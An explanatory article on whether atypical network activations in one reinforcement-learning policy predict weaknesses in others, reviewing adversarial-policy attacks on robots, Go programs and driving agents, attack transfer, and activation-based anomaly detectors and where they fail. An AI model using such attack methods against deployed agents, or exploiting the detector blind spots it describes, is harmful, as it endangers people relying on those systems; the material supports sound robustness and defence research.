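# Do atypical activations in one reinforcement learning system predict vulnerabilities in others?

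## The argument from atypical activations to shared weaknesses

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by having it try actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and adjusting it towards whatever earned more reward. Researchers have used the method to build Go programs stronger than any human player and simulated robots that wrestle and take penalty kicks, but they have also found many ways to make such systems fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that beat simulated robots by behaving oddly. They found that the losing networks' activations, or internal values, were far from those in an ordinary match.

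The link between unusual activations and failure may hold only for a handful of robots. It might also hold for learned systems generally, in which case other networks may fail in the same way when someone pushes them out of their usual range. Reaching that broader conclusion takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### Policies, networks and activations

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a policy as a function from observations to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. In deep reinforcement learning, the function is a neural network.

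The network has layers between its input and its output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every observation. For the simulated robots, Gleave and colleagues recorded two layers of 64 units each, which gave them 128 activations at every instant of a match. Activations are atypical (also called out-of-distribution or off-distribution) when they are improbable under a statistical model fitted to activations from ordinary play.

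The word "distribution" comes from the study of classifiers, where it refers to inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, that data are out-of-distribution if they do not come from the training distribution, the source of the training examples. Engineers watch for such data because networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training examples. A photograph classifier can be trained on a fixed set of examples, but a policy's own actions affect what it observes next. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) points out that the training algorithm and even the random starting weights alter which states a policy encounters while it learns. Strictly speaking, two policies trained on the same game therefore have different training distributions.

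Self-play ties the training distribution to the policy even more closely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises at a suitable pace, but the learner meets only opponents that resemble it. In theory, if a policy reached a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent could hold it below the result that perfect play guarantees. Self-play is a popular way to approximate such a policy, but *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) notes that it may not converge on one.

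### Two ways to attack a policy

The victim is the policy under attack. Its weights stay fixed while the attacker works, as they would in a product whose makers froze it after testing.

An attacker with access to the victim's sensors can use an input perturbation, a small change made directly to what the victim observes. In a video game, the attacker might slightly raise some pixel values and lower others, by amounts computed to shift the network's output towards a bad action. Attackers rarely have such access. In Gleave's example, another driver can influence what a car's camera records but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

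The alternative is an adversarial policy, in which the attacker controls another agent in the same environment and trains it to make one particular victim fail. Everything the victim observes is then physically possible, though it may be very strange. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction and shows that the hostile agent need not take a direct part in the victim's task.

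### The argument in four steps

No publication seems to make the whole argument that atypical activations in one system predict weaknesses in other systems, so the version below is reconstructed from published findings. Gleave and colleagues reported atypical activations in their robot games but did not claim that these predict anything about other kinds of system.

1. An attack drives the victim's activations outside their normal range.
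2. The victim fails because its activations are outside that range.
3. The cause of the failure lies in something that other learned systems have in common with the victim.
4. So those other systems are vulnerable too.

Step 1 is a matter of measurement. It takes a record of normal play, a statistical model fitted to part of that record, another part held back as a check, and a second record of the same victim under attack. For the simulated robots the evidence is good: the adversary produced the least probable activations of all the opponents compared. But a victim can also fail while its activations look ordinary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, draw attention to in-distribution errors, mistakes on inputs that closely resemble the training data. Suppose an attack exploited a mistake of that kind and other systems made the same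 mistake. The other systems would be vulnerable, for a shared reason, and nobody would have seen anything unusual in the activations. (Step 2 as worded would fall along with step 1, and some other account of the failure would have to replace it.)

Step 2 is a causal claim, and here the argument is weaker than it looks. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is right,

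D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. Nothing forces this set to coincide with the training distribution. When they brightened a set of test photographs, a classifier that had labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly still managed 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, and 37.9% at a factor of four. Unusual inputs made errors more common without making them certain. A policy has no answer key, so "right" has to mean something like "earns about its usual reward", but the same gap opens up. In the robot games an opponent that moved at random produced activations nearly as improbable as the adversary's, and in most of the games it won less than 1% of the time. Being far from normal was plainly not enough to make those victims lose.

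The atypical activations might even be a by-product. An opponent that lies on the floor could produce unusual values throughout the network even if the victim fell because of a few ordinary ones. Step 2 would then be false, but the real cause might still be common to many systems. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the activations directly, for instance by moving them back into their normal range while leaving everything else alone, and see whether the victim recovers.

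Step 3 is difficult because two systems usually share several things, such as an architecture, a training recipe, a task and sometimes weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) identifies the training environments as a common cause. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of such an environment.) On this account, the environments contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help with the task but that a small change to the input can reverse. Testing which shared factor is responsible requires varying one while keeping the others fixed.

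*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) comes close to doing this for OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a model of images and text. The robot completed 68.8% of its tasks on average without an attack, and 48.2% with a blank patch in view. A patch optimised on a model that shared both OpenVLA's visual encoder and its language network cut success to 35.5%. A patch optimised the same way on a model that shared only the language network cut it to 44.6%, not much lower than with the blank patch. So the visual encoder seems to be the part that matters. However, the model that shared both parts was OpenVLA's direct ancestor, and an inherited weakness is much less surprising than one that arises twice independently.

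Even if the first two steps hold, step 3 can fail if the cause is a quirk of one training run. Other systems might still be vulnerable because of their own quirks, but then the conclusion would be true only by coincidence.

The direct test of step 4 is to attack the other system. That system can share the cause and still survive the attack if something else protects it, such as a search procedure that checks moves before playing them or training against a wider range of opponents.

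There is also a question of what "in common" can mean for activations, since two networks can behave identically with quite different internal values. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a small proof. Let one network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its list of activations and w a list of output weights. Let another have activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input harms both equally. Now add a vector δ directly to the activations. The first output changes by w · δ and the other by w · (Qδ), which is in general a different number.

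Both attacks described earlier, the input perturbation and the adversarial policy, reach the victim through its observations, so this result does not rule out their transfer to a second system. The two systems need to share the behaviour of the whole function, but their activations may look nothing alike. The toy case also favours the argument in one respect, because a statistical model refitted to the second network's activations would mark the same inputs as atypical. This happens because an invertible linear map shifts every log-likelihood by the same constant. Separately trained networks are never related this simply, so the question needs experiments.

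### Three meanings of transfer

"Vulnerable too" is ambiguous. In an invented example, two firms each train a table-tennis robot. An attacker trains an opponent against robot A, the source, and the opponent learns to hold its bat still below the table for two seconds before serving. Robot A steps back and misses the ball. The attacker then turns to robot B, the target.

Suppose the same opponent, with no further training, also makes robot B step back and miss. This is zero-shot transfer, in which an attack built on the source works unchanged on the target.

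Or suppose robot B plays on after a two-second pause, but steps back when the attacker extends the pause to five seconds. The original attack fails on robot B, but the robots still share a weakness because both misjudge a motionless bat.

Finally, suppose robot B copes with motionless bats of every kind. The attacker repeats the whole training procedure against robot B and gets an opponent that wins with high, slow lobs. This is method transfer, because the same procedure found an attack on each robot, even though the two attacks are unrelated.

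The prediction in step 4 is different in each case. If the step is about zero-shot transfer, it predicts that a particular opponent will beat robot B, which a run of matches can test. If it is about a shared weakness, the result of a match doesn't settle whether robot B has that weakness, because the opponent might lose only because the attacker hasn't found the right adaptation, or win only because it has a good serve. If it is about method transfer, the prediction barely depends on robot A's activations. A fresh search against robot B would have found the lobs even if those activations had been entirely normal.

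A claim that an attack method transfers also needs to state how much search is allowed. Any policy short of a Nash equilibrium has some opponent that can exploit it, so it is almost uninformative to say that a long enough search will find an attack. The robot-game result is significant because the adversaries trained for less than 3% of their victims' timesteps.

In real cases too, an attack method can work against different victims without showing that they share a weakness. After Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim to resist one adversary, that adversary mostly lost, but a new run of the attack found another that won by tripping the victim up. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Go, where defences stopped the known attacks but not qualitatively new ones. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) uses victims' internal activations to build attacks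 on both football-playing agents and language models. Access to the activations helped in both cases, which shows that the method transfers between very different systems but is not evidence that they share a weakness.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a study of defences for robot policies, tests each policy first against a fixed adversarial patch and then against a new patch optimised for that policy. It measures the two separately, since a fixed patch may fail only because it was not built for the policy being tested.

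### Partial versions in print

Several authors have argued, without mentioning activations, that one system's vulnerability extends to others, but they have meant different kinds of transfer. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) makes the strong zero-shot claim that an adversarial input built for one classifier works on most others that perform the same task, whatever their architecture, parameters or training data. The paper then relies on this claim about classifiers to attack policies.

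Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) come nearest to the argument examined here in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Their team had beaten the Go program KataGo, and another team had separately beaten a version of AlphaZero, whose combination of self-play and search KataGo follows. Gleave and colleagues call the two distinct exploits "strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable". Two unrelated exploits are good evidence of method transfer but weaker evidence of a common cause. The better evidence of a common cause is that one Go strategy, once people had learned it, worked against several programs.

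*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the broadest claim. Its "best guess" is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every contemporary machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial task. This is a claim about method transfer that also gives a rough level of resources an attacker would need. The essay supports it with a long record of successful attacks on image classifiers, language models, robot policies and Go programs. It concedes that results in Go may not generalise, but argues that Go programs should have been unusually hard to exploit because they are designed to resist an opponent.

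## Attacking a policy through an opponent's behaviour

Gleave and colleagues did not train the robots they attacked. They used policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had released in 2018, along with the simulated games those policies play. The robots had learned in pairs by self-play, each facing randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. (A timestep is one round in which both robots observe and act.)

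### Turning a game into a training environment

A two-player Markov game formally models such a contest. It has a set of states S, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a rule T that gives the probability of each possible next state once both players have acted. At each timestep, the adversary (α) takes an action a_α, the victim (ν) takes an action a_ν, and the game moves from state s to a new state s′ according to T.

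Learning to play a Markov game is usually awkward because both players keep changing. The attacker has an easier problem, since the victim's weights stay fixed and its policy π_ν therefore never adapts. The attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

Here a_ν is a random draw from π_ν(· | s), the victim's action probabilities in state s. The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either formula. What remains is a single-agent problem, in which the victim's reactions belong to the surroundings just as gravity and friction do. The attacker looks for the policy that earns the largest expected value of

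Σ_t γ^t R′_α(s^(t), a_α^(t), s^(t+1)),

where the discount γ, set to 0.99, makes a reward count for 1% less with each timestep of delay.

Even an attacker who knew the simulator's physics exactly would not know T_α, because it contains the victim's network, which the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker therefore has to learn by trial and error. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. The adversary received its only reward at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. This reward did not favour odd behaviour or unusual victim activations, so any effect the adversaries had on their victims' activations was a by-product of learning to win.

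Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9% of what the victims had received. The team trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and kept the best.

The attack needs little computing power but a lot of access, because the adversary has to play all 20 million timesteps against the victim itself. Zero-shot transfer matters in practice because it would let an attacker practise on a substitute and then use the result on the real target, without needing that access.

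### Results in the robot games

In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. In Kick and Defend, the victim takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and a player wins by remaining standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants uses the same rules with four-legged robots. Every robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

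The table gives win rates against the victim, from the paper and from slides by Gleave and colleagues.

| Game | Trained adversary | Normal opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

The most striking result was in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up or touches the runner, yet the runner falls over too. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a reimplementation of the attack, reports much the same behaviour and a win rate of 71%, which is lower than the original figure but far above a normal blocker's.

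Only part of the 93% win rate in Kick and Defend is due to the attack. A goalkeeper wins whenever the ball misses the goal, so one that does nothing already wins a good share of games.

In Sumo Humans an adversary that lay down would lose at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Adversaries trained in the same way against the other two victims won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. (Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule here. Bansal's version declared a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it, whereas theirs counted the fall as a loss, which made it possible to win without contact.)

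The three Sumo victims are a small test of method transfer. They share a game, a training recipe and an architecture, but differ in the random seed, which determines their starting weights and the chance events of training. The attack procedure did much better than random play against all three, but its success varied by a factor of two. A high win rate against one victim was therefore a poor guide to the win rate against another, even among near-identical systems.

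Gleave and colleagues conclude from the results with random and motionless opponents that most of these victims can cope with unusual observations not optimised against them. The adversaries' success required searching for the particular kind of unusual observation that makes a victim fail.

### What the victim sees of its opponent

An adversary might win by physically getting in the victim's way or through what the victim observes of it. To separate the two, the team built masked victims, which have the same network as the original but always receive one fixed value for the opponent's position, typical of the start of a match. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner won 99% of its matches against the adversary that had beaten the normal runner 86% of the time. Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of matches against the masked runner and 47% against the normal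 one.

This is good evidence that the adversary in You Shall Not Pass works through the runner's observation of the adversary's body. However, the experiment changed only the input, so it does not show what goes wrong inside the network, or whether the atypical activations the team recorded caused the runner's failure or only accompanied it.

The masking results also show a cycle. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. Self-play works best without such cycles, because a policy that beats its predecessors is then stronger overall. Gleave suggests that the cycle may be why self-play left the victims open to attack. If he is right, other self-play systems in games with cycles should each have some opponent that can beat them, but his explanation gives no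 reason to expect the same opponent to beat them all.

Gleave and colleagues also hypothesised that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. They compared the two sumo games. An ant's joint positions contribute 15 numbers to its opponent's observation and a humanoid's contribute 24, and the adversaries did much worse with ants. The result fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, and a player that topples loses. The number of dimensions also can't fully explain the adversaries' success, because the humanoid adversary did far better in You Shall Not Pass, where it could lie down, than in Sumo Humans, where it could not.

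### Fine-tuning and the retrained adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, training one runner against the adversary alone and another against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each match. In both cases the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%.

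In the process, the first runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. The authors take this as a hint that the original runner relied on features that help in ordinary matches but are easy to manipulate.

They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, by lying prone so that the runner tripped over them. In their slides, the old adversary won 11% of matches against a retrained runner, while a new one won 88%. The new adversary also won 76% of matches against the original runner, which it had not trained against.

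That last number is a zero-shot transfer result, the only one that Gleave and colleagues single out in their text. It only weakly supports the argument from atypical activations, for several reasons.

The retrained runner (the source) was fine-tuned from the weights of the original runner (the target), so the two are closely related. The attack also transferred in only one direction, since the original adversary did badly against the retrained runner. This makes sense if fine-tuning removed the runner's weakness to misleading body positions but left its tendency to trip over obstacles unchanged.

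Tripping is also a different sort of failure, because a body across the path can bring down a runner whose network is behaving normally. Playing the new adversary against a masked version of the original runner would help show whether it wins by tripping, since a win that depended on contact should still occur with masking. The paper reports no such match, and its activation analysis covers the original adversaries, not the retrained ones. It therefore gives no evidence linking this transfer to activations outside the normal range.

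A better test of transfer was not possible in You Shall Not Pass, because Bansal and colleagues had released only one pair of policies for it. But Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans each have three separately trained victims. The paper's grids of win rates include matches between adversaries and victims they did not train against, but the paper draws no conclusion about transfer from them.

### Transfer between separately trained robots

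Lim and Soh (2022) tested this kind of transfer directly in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small world in which a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human moves on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human can't block the robot or take its boxes, so an ideal robot would ignore it. The robot earns 1 point for picking up each box and 2 for delivering it, for a total of 6, and loses 0.005 points per step.

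They trained five robots with PPO, identical except for the random seed, alongside a human that moved at random. All five came close to the maximum score. For each robot, they then trained three adversarial humans to minimise that robot's score. Some of these sharply reduced a robot's average score, by as much as 126%, which put it below zero. Typically the human stayed in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving until time ran out.

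Next, Lim and Soh paired each robot with the humans trained against the other four. Some of the attacks transferred. One human trained against the fourth robot reduced the third robot's average score by 6.05 points, more than the 6 points available. The same human also harmed the second robot more than an adversary trained specifically against it did. Other pairings had less effect, and Lim and Soh infer from this variation that the five policies differ.

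This is better evidence than the robot games, because the robots share no weights and the road keeps the two apart, so contact cannot explain the failures. It also qualifies the finding about dimensions, since a small observation evidently does not protect a policy by itself. The attack works even though the robot observes only 12 numbers, two of which give the human's position.

None of the five robots had much experience of a human near the edge of the map, because the human in their training took each step in a random direction and so covered little ground. Lim and Soh suggest that the adversaries exploited this by producing out-of-distribution observations. To test the idea, they trained robots alongside a human who picked a direction at random and kept to it for 5 to 15 steps, which took it across much more of the map. The effect disappeared, with average scores between 5.27 and 5.60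 across all 75 pairings of robot and adversary.

The result supports a version of the argument in which a shared gap in training experience produces a shared weakness. Lim and Soh offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they do not make clear whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, their result would resemble that of the fine-tuned runner, which held up against a familiar adversary and then lost to a new one. They inspected the weights on the robots' inputs but did not measure activations. The five robots had the same architecture, algorithm, task and training partner, so their failure cannot show how far such a weakness extends. Lim and Soh ask whether the cause is a fundamental limitation of neural network policies or a quirk of PPO.

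### Attacks on other tasks and algorithms

Peng and colleagues studied adversaries that take no direct part in the victim's task. Their experiments used the strategy game StarCraft II and a driving simulator, with algorithms such as DQN and QMIX, which learn to estimate how valuable each action is. (QMIX does this for a team of agents.) Because an attacker may not know what reward the victim is pursuing, they rewarded the adversaries for damaging the victim and delaying its task, which are visible signs of failure. They also trained a second network to estimate those rewards from the part of the scene that the adversaries could see.

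The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, and from 96% to 0% in a battle between mixed squads of ten. On a simulated highway it fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection from 72% to 28%. The attack method is therefore not limited to PPO or to wrestling robots.

It is less clear that these victims share a weakness with the robots, or even that all of them have one. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a task like driving, where three hostile cars can simply get in the way. Peng and colleagues' main table compares the attack with no attack, but has no column for neutral agents that move at random. That sort of comparison distinguished a specific weakness from general disruption in the robot games.

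Peng and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each scenario, so their results concern whether the attack method transfers between scenarios. They leave to future work whether an adversary trained against victims that use one algorithm can beat victims that use another on the same task. They cite earlier work as showing that attacks transfer strongly between different policy networks on the same task, but those attacks perturbed the networks' inputs.

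Their defence results resemble those from You Shall Not Pass. Retraining raised a team's win rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. With an existing defence called PATROL, a victim won 82% of the time against the attack in a one-on-one battle, but only 38% after the attackers retrained with a different number of adversaries.

Other researchers have tried to fit the attack more closely to its victim. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use one language model to write candidate reward functions for the adversary and another to pick the best after short training runs. For humanoid sumo, the resulting rewards include penalties for tilting and bonuses for destabilising the opponent. The attacker then learns which states are critical, meaning those in which a random action by the victim would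 cost it most, and trains further with an additional reward that applies in those states:

R_ft = (−ΔO + ΔA) · (1 − m)

ΔO is the predicted change in the victim's next observation, ΔA is the predicted change in its next action, and m is 0 in critical states and 1 elsewhere. The adversary therefore earns the most reward when it changes the victim's observation only slightly but its action a lot.

This matters for step 1 of the argument, the claim that an attack drives activations out of their normal range. Gleave's adversaries could behave in any way, however unusual, whereas this reward penalises large changes in the victim's observations. It measures those changes against the observation that actually came next, not against ordinary play, so an adversary could still drift far from normal over a whole match, though the reward does not encourage this. An attack of this kind might succeed while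 the victim's activations stay close to their usual range. Jiang and colleagues also design their rewards around the vulnerabilities of one victim, so there is less reason to expect the trained adversary to beat another.

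## Measuring atypical activations and testing whether they explain failure

To measure whether a network's activations are atypical, researchers fit a model to its activations during ordinary play. The result depends as much on which play they record as on which model they use. For the simulated robots, the model was a Gaussian mixture fitted to activations from play against one normal opponent.

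### The Gaussian mixture

Gleave and colleagues combined the activations from the victim's two 64-unit layers into a vector h of 128 numbers at each timestep. They recorded 20,000 timesteps of the victim against each opponent. They used one normal opponent for both the reference record and a separate validation record. The remaining records came from other normal opponents, an opponent that moved at random, and the adversary.

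A Gaussian mixture treats the reference vectors as draws from several bell-shaped clouds:

p(h) = Σ_k w_k N(h; μ_k, C_k), k = 1, …, 20

Here w_k is the share of the vectors that belongs to cloud k, μ_k is the cloud's centre, and C_k is its covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. The score for an opponent is the average log-likelihood of the activations it produces in the victim,

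L = (1/T) Σ_t log p(h_t), with T = 20,000.

If L falls well below its value on the validation record, the victim's activations were on average improbable by the standard of ordinary play.

The team tried mixtures of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 clouds, with either full covariance matrices or diagonal ones, which ignore correlations between units. They compared the mixtures by their likelihood on the validation record and by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for every extra parameter. Twenty clouds with full covariance ranked first for most pairs of game and victim and second for the rest. This is a large model, with about 168,000 parameters, because each full covariance matrix for 128 units has 8,256 free entries. The 20,000 vectors are also far from independent, since those recorded moments apart in the same match are nearly alike. Without the validation record, it would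 be hard to tell whether activations looked atypical because the opponent was unusual or because the model had overfitted.

The adversary produced the lowest likelihood, and the random opponent's was only slightly higher. Unfamiliar normal opponents mostly scored almost as well as the validation record, which suggests that the model had captured ordinary play and not just one opponent's habits. In Sumo Humans, however, the unfamiliar normal opponents scored as low as the random one.

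The measurement omits part of the victims' state in Kick and Defend and the sumo games. Those victims have a recurrent memory (an LSTM) that carries information from one timestep to the next, but the 128 numbers come only from the feed-forward layers. You Shall Not Pass, the game with the clearest attack, has no such memory, but it has the weakest control. Only one blocker was released for it, so nobody could check whether an unfamiliar but ordinary blocker would produce activations as atypical as the adversary does.

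*DeepFense* (2017) modelled activations in this way before the robot study. It fitted Gaussian mixtures to the activations of classifiers and found most adversarial inputs in regions of low density. It measured activations in a copy of the classifier, retrained to make their clusters more compact, whereas Gleave and colleagues did not change the victim's network.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

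Gleave and colleagues also drew the activations as points on a plane, using a method called t-SNE and 5,000 timesteps per opponent. The method first turns distances between the 128-number vectors into neighbour probabilities,

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²),

and then arranges the points on the plane so that neighbour probabilities computed there match these as closely as possible. It picks the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity.

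In the plots, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent form clearly separate groups. This is reasonable evidence that the three kinds of activation seldom mix, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together. However, the method barely constrains the width of the gaps between groups, because two vectors that are far apart have a neighbour probability close to zero, and so do two that are ten times further apart.

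The size of a group is just as hard to interpret, because points in a sparse region get a large σ_i and points in a dense region a small one, which tends to even out differences in density. Gleave and colleagues remark that the activations are most widely dispersed for the adversary, less so for the random opponent, and least for the normal opponent. They may be right, but showing it would require the variances of the original vectors. The plot is also better suited to illustration than to testing, because they chose its perplexity of 250 from eight candidates to give the clearest picture.

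### Distance from normal and effect on the action

An idealised victim makes it easier to see what a distance in activation space measures. Suppose that in ordinary play its 128 units are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance from the mean is

d² = h_1² + h_2² + … + h_128².

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so d² has mean 128 and variance 256, or a standard deviation of 16. A typical vector therefore lies far from the mean, at a distance of about √128, or 11.3.

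Suppose an opponent shifts every unit by half a standard deviation. The shift is unremarkable in any single unit, which is further than that from its mean most of the time. But each shift adds 0.25 to the average of that unit's squared term, and together they add 128 × 0.25 = 32. The average of d² therefore rises from 128 to 160, two standard deviations above normal, and the log-likelihood falls by 16 on average.

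Averaging over a long record makes much smaller shifts detectable. With 20,000 independent timesteps, the standard error of the average d² would be 16/√20,000, or about 0.11. A shift of one twentieth of a standard deviation in each unit adds 0.32, which is nearly three standard errors. Real timesteps are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but a confidence interval around L can still show that a difference is real even when it is too small to meaningfully affect the victim.

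In real networks the units are correlated, and the distance uses the covariance matrix to adjust for this. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by one standard deviation, the squared distance is 2/1.9, or about 1. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, it is 2/0.1 = 20. Each unit changes by the same amount in both cases, but during ordinary play the two rarely move this far in opposite directions.

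The example also needs an output layer to determine what the victim does. Let the victim step left when y = w · h is positive and right when it is negative, and let w be 1 for the first unit and 0 for the other 127. At this moment h_1 is 0.3, so y is 0.3 and the victim steps left.

Adding 3 to each of the other 127 units raises the squared distance by 1,143 on average, which is 71 standard deviations, but the victim still steps left. Changing only h_1, from 0.3 to −0.3, makes the victim step right but leaves the squared distance unchanged, because 0.3 and −0.3 have the same square.

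Real networks spread their output weights over many units, but the geometry is the same. A change δ in the last layer alters the output by w · δ, so only the component of δ along w has an effect, and the smallest change that reverses the action has length |y|/‖w‖. A layer of 64 units that feeds ten outputs has at least 54 independent directions in which the activations can move without changing the outputs. Earlier layers are more complicated because their activations pass through further nonlinear functions, so a shift that has no effect when it is small may have one when it is large.

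This could be why the random opponent does so little damage. It may push the victim's activations a long way, but mostly in directions that have no effect on the output layer's result. The likelihoods cannot be used to test this because they combine every direction into one number.

### Other scores, layers and reference records

The squared distance in the example is a special case of the Mahalanobis distance,

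M(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ),

which amounts to using a mixture with one cloud. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest vector in the reference record instead, and so makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Density models such as mixtures and kernel estimates fall in between, with a smooth estimate of how common each region is. Other scores use a network's failure to predict or reconstruct what it is shown.

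In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight scores on a simulated lunar lander flown by a trained policy. They fitted each score to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a timestep after the fault scores higher than one from a normal flight. Guessing gives 0.5.

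| Score | What makes a timestep atypical | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics model | The next state is far from every prediction sampled for that state and action | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | A short window has unusual averages, slopes or similar statistics | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | Few normal data lie nearby | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictors of the next state disagree | 0.720 |
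| Autoencoder | A network trained to rebuild normal data rebuilds it badly | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | It is far from the mean after allowing for correlations | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | The flight moves away quickly from similar normal flights | 0.539 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations from normal build up over time | 0.495 |

These scores are computed from the lander's states and movements rather than the policy's activations, and the benchmark tests whether a score detects the fault, not whether the lander crashes. The benchmark therefore does not bear directly on step 2, but it does show how much the result depends on which score is used. Kernel density reached 0.997 when the observations jumped to a new range. When the sensors lagged, the best of the eight scores reached only 0.697, because each delayed reading is ordinary but arrives at the wrong time. The mixture model for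 the robots also scores each timestep separately, so it would miss ordinary activations that occur in an abnormal order.

The Lyapunov score seemed to detect faults well until Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty timestep with the same moment of a normal flight. Its performance then fell almost to chance, because the score changes over the course of any flight, faulty or not. The likelihoods for the robots are averaged over all timesteps, without controlling for time in this way. If matches against the adversary tend to be longer or shorter than normal ones, part of the difference in likelihood could come from the stage of the match.

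*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) models transitions, the steps from one state to the next, to try to detect both strange states and strange dynamics. It calibrates its threshold to guarantee a chosen detection rate, and reports improvements of up to 17% over earlier methods. The guarantee does not cover how well the policy copes with unfamiliar conditions.

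Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) made the activation measurement most similar to the robot one in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using policies trained with PPO on six Atari games. They compressed the 512 units of the last hidden layer to 50 dimensions and fitted one Gaussian for each action the policy might choose. They scored each game frame by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian. If the activations are Gaussian, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so 5% of ordinary frames should score above 67.5, and the team could set a threshold without seeing an abnormal frame.

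They tested the threshold on an even mix of ordinary and abnormal frames, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the Breakout policy, it classified 88.3% of frames correctly when the abnormal ones carried a very small adversarial perturbation, but 50.4% when they came from Asterix, a different game. The detector evidently accepted nearly all of the Asterix frames as normal, whereas a person would have judged them abnormal.

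Zhang and colleagues then changed only how they estimated the means and covariances, fitting them to the most tightly clustered part of the reference record so that a few extreme frames could not distort them. This robust version raised the accuracy on Asterix frames to 90.6%. The network and the foreign frames were the same in both tests, so whether an Asterix screen counts as atypical for a Breakout policy depends heavily on the estimation method. The robust version did not help everywhere, and both versions failed on Space Invaders frames shown to the Asterix policy.

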